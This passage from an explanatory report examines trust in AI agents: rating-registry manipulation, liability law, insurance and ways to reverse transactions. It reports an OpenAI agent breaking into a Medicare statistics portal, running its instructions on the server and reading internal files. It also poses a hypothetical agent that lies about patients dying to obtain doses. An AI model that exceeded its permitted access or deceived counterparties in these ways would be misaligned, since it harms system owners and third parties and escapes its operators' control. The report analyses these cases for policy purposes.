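But fake praise alone doesn't explain two of the results. On Ethereum, flagged ratings raised the scores of agents that also had other ratings by a median of 11 points, but on BNB Smart Chain they lowered them by 9. Some of the activity may have been automatic posting that wasn't meant to help or harm any particular agent. On Base, ratings that claimed proof of payment were just as likely to be flagged as those that didn't. Xiong and colleagues conclude that an unverified proof is worthless, but they matched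 668 of these proofs to real transfers into a single escrow system. Either the coordinated reviewers paid real money, or the method flagged some genuine customers.

Manipulation cost little, whoever the fakes were. A new record cost the lens seller a cent, and a rating on Base cost about a quarter of that. There was also little to steal. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total. The researchers did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score, and with such small amounts, few people would have had much reason to check one carefully.

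The designers of ERC-8004 had warned that fake ratings could distort a simple average. They expected other services to decide which reviewers to count, but those services had barely developed after three and a half months. The study is therefore strong evidence that an open registry can't support trust between strangers without a filter on reviewers. It did not test registries that restrict who can join or rate.

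### Registries with a gatekeeper

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, notes that an agent can't just appear as a party to a deal in conventional finance. Somebody has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks, and settle who is liable. Governments have begun to ask for records of AI systems too. Otsuka and colleagues describe guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency that calls for registries of trusted agents with short-lived credentials, and a Chinese scheme that creates an official record for each registered public AI service. These sources describe the rules but don't show how often dishonest operators get past them.

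Research on platforms for human customers suggests that gatekeepers help. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, with those on TripAdvisor, where anyone could. Hotels with the most to gain from faking reviews had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and their neighbours had relatively more bad ones. Requiring a purchase evidently discouraged some fake reviews.

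Making fake reviews more expensive doesn't stop them all. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found Amazon sellers using Facebook groups to recruit customers who would buy a product, post a five-star review and get a refund from the seller. Each fake review cost the seller roughly the price of the product instead of a fraction of a cent, but many sellers still thought it worthwhile. After sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell, which suggests that many of the products were poor.

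AI agents could make this kind of fraud easier. The Amazon sellers had to find people willing to take part, but Otsuka and colleagues observe that an operator needs only enough computing power to start more agents. A thousand agents could each make a small real purchase and leave a plausible review. A platform would therefore have to verify operators and count all of an operator's agents as one reviewer.

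Operators can acquire new identities too, since setting up a company in many countries costs no more than a few hundred dollars. That cost would stop the lens seller from starting again over $50, but it would not deter someone whose agent was about to receive the pharmacist's $40,000.

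## Liability and insurance for what AI agents do

If a dealer's AI agent takes the pharmacist's $40,000 and sends nothing, a bad rating won't get the hospital's money back. The hospital could sue the dealer if it can find him, but it would gain nothing by suing the agent, which has no money and no fear of legal penalties. Some writers conclude that the law can do little to support trust in AI agents.

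### The argument from sanctions

A human seller has a reason to be honest if he could lose his savings, licence or reputation by cheating. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that sanctions can't make an AI agent trustworthy in this way, because it has nothing to lose and nobody can shame it, imprison it or meaningfully fine it. Xu would instead rely on software that holds the payment and releases it when the work is done.

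One response is to give agents something to lose. Xu wants them to have their own wallets and to stake their reputations as collateral. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes that some AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and go to court. But a fine influences an agent only if the agent acts to avoid losing money, and somebody would have to show that it does. The wallet could also protect the operator, who could put $200 in it, send the agent to do $40,000 worth of business, and avoid paying more than $200 in claims. *Of, for, and by the People* (Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, 2017) warned that people might use legal personality for machines to avoid liability in this way.

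A better reply is that a sanction only has to reach someone who can control the conduct. The law worked like this long before AI. Employers pay for harm their employees do at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. In Germany, the keeper of a car is liable for injuries it causes even when someone else was driving. Manufacturers pay when a bottle explodes. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, an opinion piece, applies this to AI developers, arguing that politicians don't have to decide whether better training or better isolation would prevent break-ins, because developers will work it out if they have to pay for failures.

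None of these precedents fits an AI agent exactly. An employer who is liable for what an employee does can threaten to fire him. A bottle can't be deterred by any threat, but it doesn't make choices either. An AI agent chooses how to do its work, as an employee does, but has nothing to lose. The reply therefore depends on how much control the liable company has over the agent.

### An act that nobody intended

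Suppose the pharmacist's agent falsely tells a supplier that patients will die tonight. Nobody told it to lie, and it had never lied in the developer's tests or in a year of work at the hospital. The supplier sends the hospital 500 doses she had promised to a clinic. The clinic cancels a contract worth $8,000 to her, and one of its patients becomes seriously ill without the drug.

Liability can influence the decisions people make before an agent acts, even if nobody could have predicted this particular lie. The hospital chose to give the agent an email account instead of a list of approved wholesalers, and the developer chose how thoroughly to test it. If both expect to pay for surprises, they have a reason to limit the damage a surprise can do.

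How much liability influences developers is less certain. If a developer doesn't know which change in training would have prevented the lie, larger damages won't make its agents much more honest. Liability then mainly reduces the supplier's loss and does little to raise the chance that the next agent tells her the truth. By Coleman's condition, the smaller loss may still be enough for her to deal with the agent. The clinic's patient, however, needed the drug more than she needs compensation.

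Control may also be divided among several companies. The law firm BTO notes in *When AI goes rogue* that an agent may combine one company's model with another's cloud servers and a customer's own code. Some failures arise between agents that each work as intended. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that no single organisation's controls can address these failures.

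In a simple case from 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs to price the same textbook on flies. The first kept setting its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second kept setting its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Each rule was harmless by itself, so if another program had bought the book, it would have been hard to say which bookseller was at fault.

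### Contract and negligence

An AI system is not a legal person, so courts generally treat it as a tool of whoever uses it. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, lets programs form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the terms. If the pharmacist's agent orders the doses at twice the usual price, the hospital will normally have to pay.

A court may make an exception for an obvious mistake. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led trading programs to agree on trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, but in 2020 the Singapore Court of Appeal held that it had no right to do so, after asking what the programmer on the winning side had known when he wrote his program. That question makes sense for a program with fixed rules but would reveal much less about a trained model.

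Negligence doesn't require a contract. The injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. In *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents*, Mo, Kang and colleagues (2025) distinguish negligence, which requires only that a person caused damage they should have foreseen and avoided, from responsibility based on intention, which requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts.

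Much depends on how broadly a court describes what was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A lamp fell in, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted badly burned a boy. The House of Lords still allowed his claim, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. The supplier could likewise argue that AI systems often make false claims, so it doesn't matter that nobody expected this one. She would still have to prove that the hospital or the developer was careless, and they hold most of the evidence.

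Companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming their AI systems. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his flight, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. After the attack on Hugging Face, experts quoted by GovTech warned that attributing too much to AI could give technology companies a way to avoid liability. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

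### Product liability after 9 December 2026

The European Union has gone further by removing the need to prove carelessness. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. The rules expressly count software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume either point once she shows it is likely. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. When several companies are liable, she can claim the whole amount from any one of them, so she doesn't have to work out who built which part.

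Under these rules, it can still be hard to hold a developer liable for an act that nobody foresaw. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts have yet to decide what people may expect of an agent that chooses how to carry out its task. A developer can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, unless the member state has excluded this defence. Developers of AI models may rely on this defence often, since researchers can't yet explain much of what the models do.

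The directive also lets only individuals claim, and only for some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. The next table shows roughly how the supplier and the clinic's patient would fare if all this had happened in the EU, though details vary between countries.

| Route | What the claimant must show | The supplier's $8,000 | The clinic's patient |
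|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The hospital broke a promise or misled her into the deal | Possibly recoverable from the hospital | No claim, because she had no contract with the hospital |
| Negligence | Carelessness and a foreseeable kind of harm | Possibly recoverable, because she relied on a false statement | Possible, but the agent's lie is several steps from her illness |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Not covered | Covered if the agent was defective and caused her illness |

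The woman who lost $600 on a camera and the applicant whom the scoring software unfairly rejected couldn't use the directive either. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have helped them. It would have made fault-based claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's ordinary law.

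### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case in Australia shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible for what an AI agent does. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got the portal's server to carry out its instructions, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

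OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August. They told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explained why a prosecution would be difficult. Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, but an agent without legal personality can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had intent or knowledge, which is very hard if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. The argument from sanctions is therefore fairly strong for crimes that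 require intent, even when the accused is a company.

OpenAI did answer to politicians. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney after Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI would now notify those affected by an incident before it fully understood what had happened. It had recently alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

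The legal consequences were slight. The federal police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and OpenAI was not expected to face consequences, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which is compiled from other outlets' reports. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review possible incidents worldwide, so two days of the review cost as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation of Illinois's audit law. But OpenAI chose to pay for the review, and another company might not.

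On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by the AI models they develop, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prosecutors would then no longer have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The government also promised a regulator that could penalise companies. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The published review creates no new duty to report incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

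A duty to report will need careful design, because a company that reports a breach may be punished for something nobody else would have found. Suppose the fine for a breach is $10 million and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering one that goes unreported. Reporting costs the company $10 million, while staying silent costs it $1 million on average. Even if companies that report promptly pay only $2 million, silence is cheaper unless the fine for a concealed breach exceeds $20 million. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward in time should get some protection, but the discount in this example wouldn't be enough on its own.

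### What an insurer adds

A right to compensation is worth little if the person who owes it can't pay. Insurance helps because the insurer usually has more money than its customer. In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim of a crash first and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer later. The victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue about whose software failed.

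Insurers also set prices, which can correct a weakness of liability. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 million in damage. A safeguard costing $300,000 a year would halve that chance, preventing $500,000 a year in expected damage. But the company can't lose more than $10 million, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected losses by only $50,000 a year, and the company won't buy it. If the law required insurance for the full $100 million, an insurer that priced the risk correctly would charge about $500,000 a year less if the company used the safeguard, which would then pay for itself.

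An insurer can set the right price only if it can tell whether the customer's safeguards work, so it has a reason to inspect them. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has insured boilers and sent engineers to examine them since 1866. The company loses money if its engineers are wrong, while an auditor hired by a developer usually has less at stake.

Researchers disagree about how often insurers behave this way. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to make their customers safer. The problem is probably worse for AI agents than for boilers, because insurers have few records of past losses to base prices on, and a model may change before they collect more.

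### What insurers cover and exclude

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistake even though it never included that risk in the premium. Some insurers are now removing this cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to exclude them yet.

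Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay out when a model performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it, for example if a chatbot's share of correct answers falls from 95 to 85 percent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, combines insurance for agents with its own safety standard and audits.

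These policies give an insured company's customers more reason to deal with its agents, if the customers know what the policy covers. A policy that covers poor performance may pay the company that bought a chatbot but not the people the chatbot misinformed. A supplier who hears that the hospital's agent is "insured" should ask whether the policy would pay her.

### Losses that insurance cannot carry

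An insurer collects small premiums from many customers and pays the few who have losses. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $100,000 because of an AI agent. The expected total is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will rarely exceed $13 million, and the insurer can easily prepare for that. If all the companies use the same model and one flaw affects them all, there is instead a 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 billion. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would need 100 years of premiums at that rate to cover one such loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon made much the same point to the Financial Times, saying the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company but not 10,000 losses at once.

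A single developer could also cause more damage than it can pay for or insure. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Nuclear power offers a partial model. US law requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. The same law limits the operators' total liability, so the public bears any losses above that limit. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) suggests instead that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the danger while they still have the money.

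Money is also a poor remedy for some harms. The Medicare breach caused little financial loss, so an insurer would have had little to pay. The main harm was to people's confidence in a health system they value, and a payment to Services Australia wouldn't restore it.

### Settling disputes and undoing transactions

Most dealings between agents involve too little money to justify a lawsuit. Xu proposes using a *smart contract* instead, a program on a blockchain that holds the buyer's money and pays the seller when it receives proof that the work is finished. It replaces both the escrow service and the court. This works if a computer can check the proof, as when one agent pays another to solve an equation. Somebody still has to judge whether the shutter of a second-hand camera works, because no program can check that from a blockchain.

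Kleros, an online arbitration service, uses human jurors drawn at random from people who have deposited tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority gain tokens from those who don't, so they have a reason to vote for the answer they expect others to give. That answer is usually correct when the evidence is clear, but in a difficult case the rule may reward the obvious answer instead of the correct one. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, provides evidence for disputes by having the buyer sign a record of what she authorised. If her agent pays $900 for a camera, anyone can see from the record that her limit was $600.

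Other proposals would let people reverse what an agent has done. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *rollbacks*, which would void or undo an agent's actions. GoEX, a prototype that Patil, Zhang and colleagues described in 2024, pairs actions with a way to undo them where one exists. When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can reach.

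Stock exchanges have long experience with such reversals. After prices collapsed for a few minutes on 6 May 2010, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier prices. They then set clearer rules about which trades they would cancel. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for 45 minutes, and the exchanges let most of the trades stand because they did not qualify for cancellation under those rules. Knight lost about $460 million, but the firms that had traded with it could rely on their trades, and every trading firm had a new reason to test its software.

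Any right to reverse a payment shifts risk to the person who receives it. If the camera buyer can take back her $600 within 30 days, she is safer, but a dishonest buyer could keep the camera and take back the money. An escrow service that waits three days for her to inspect the camera would protect both her and the seller better. Some actions can't be undone. Services Australia could delete the test file that OpenAI's agent left on its server, but it couldn't undo the agent's access to files the agent had already read.
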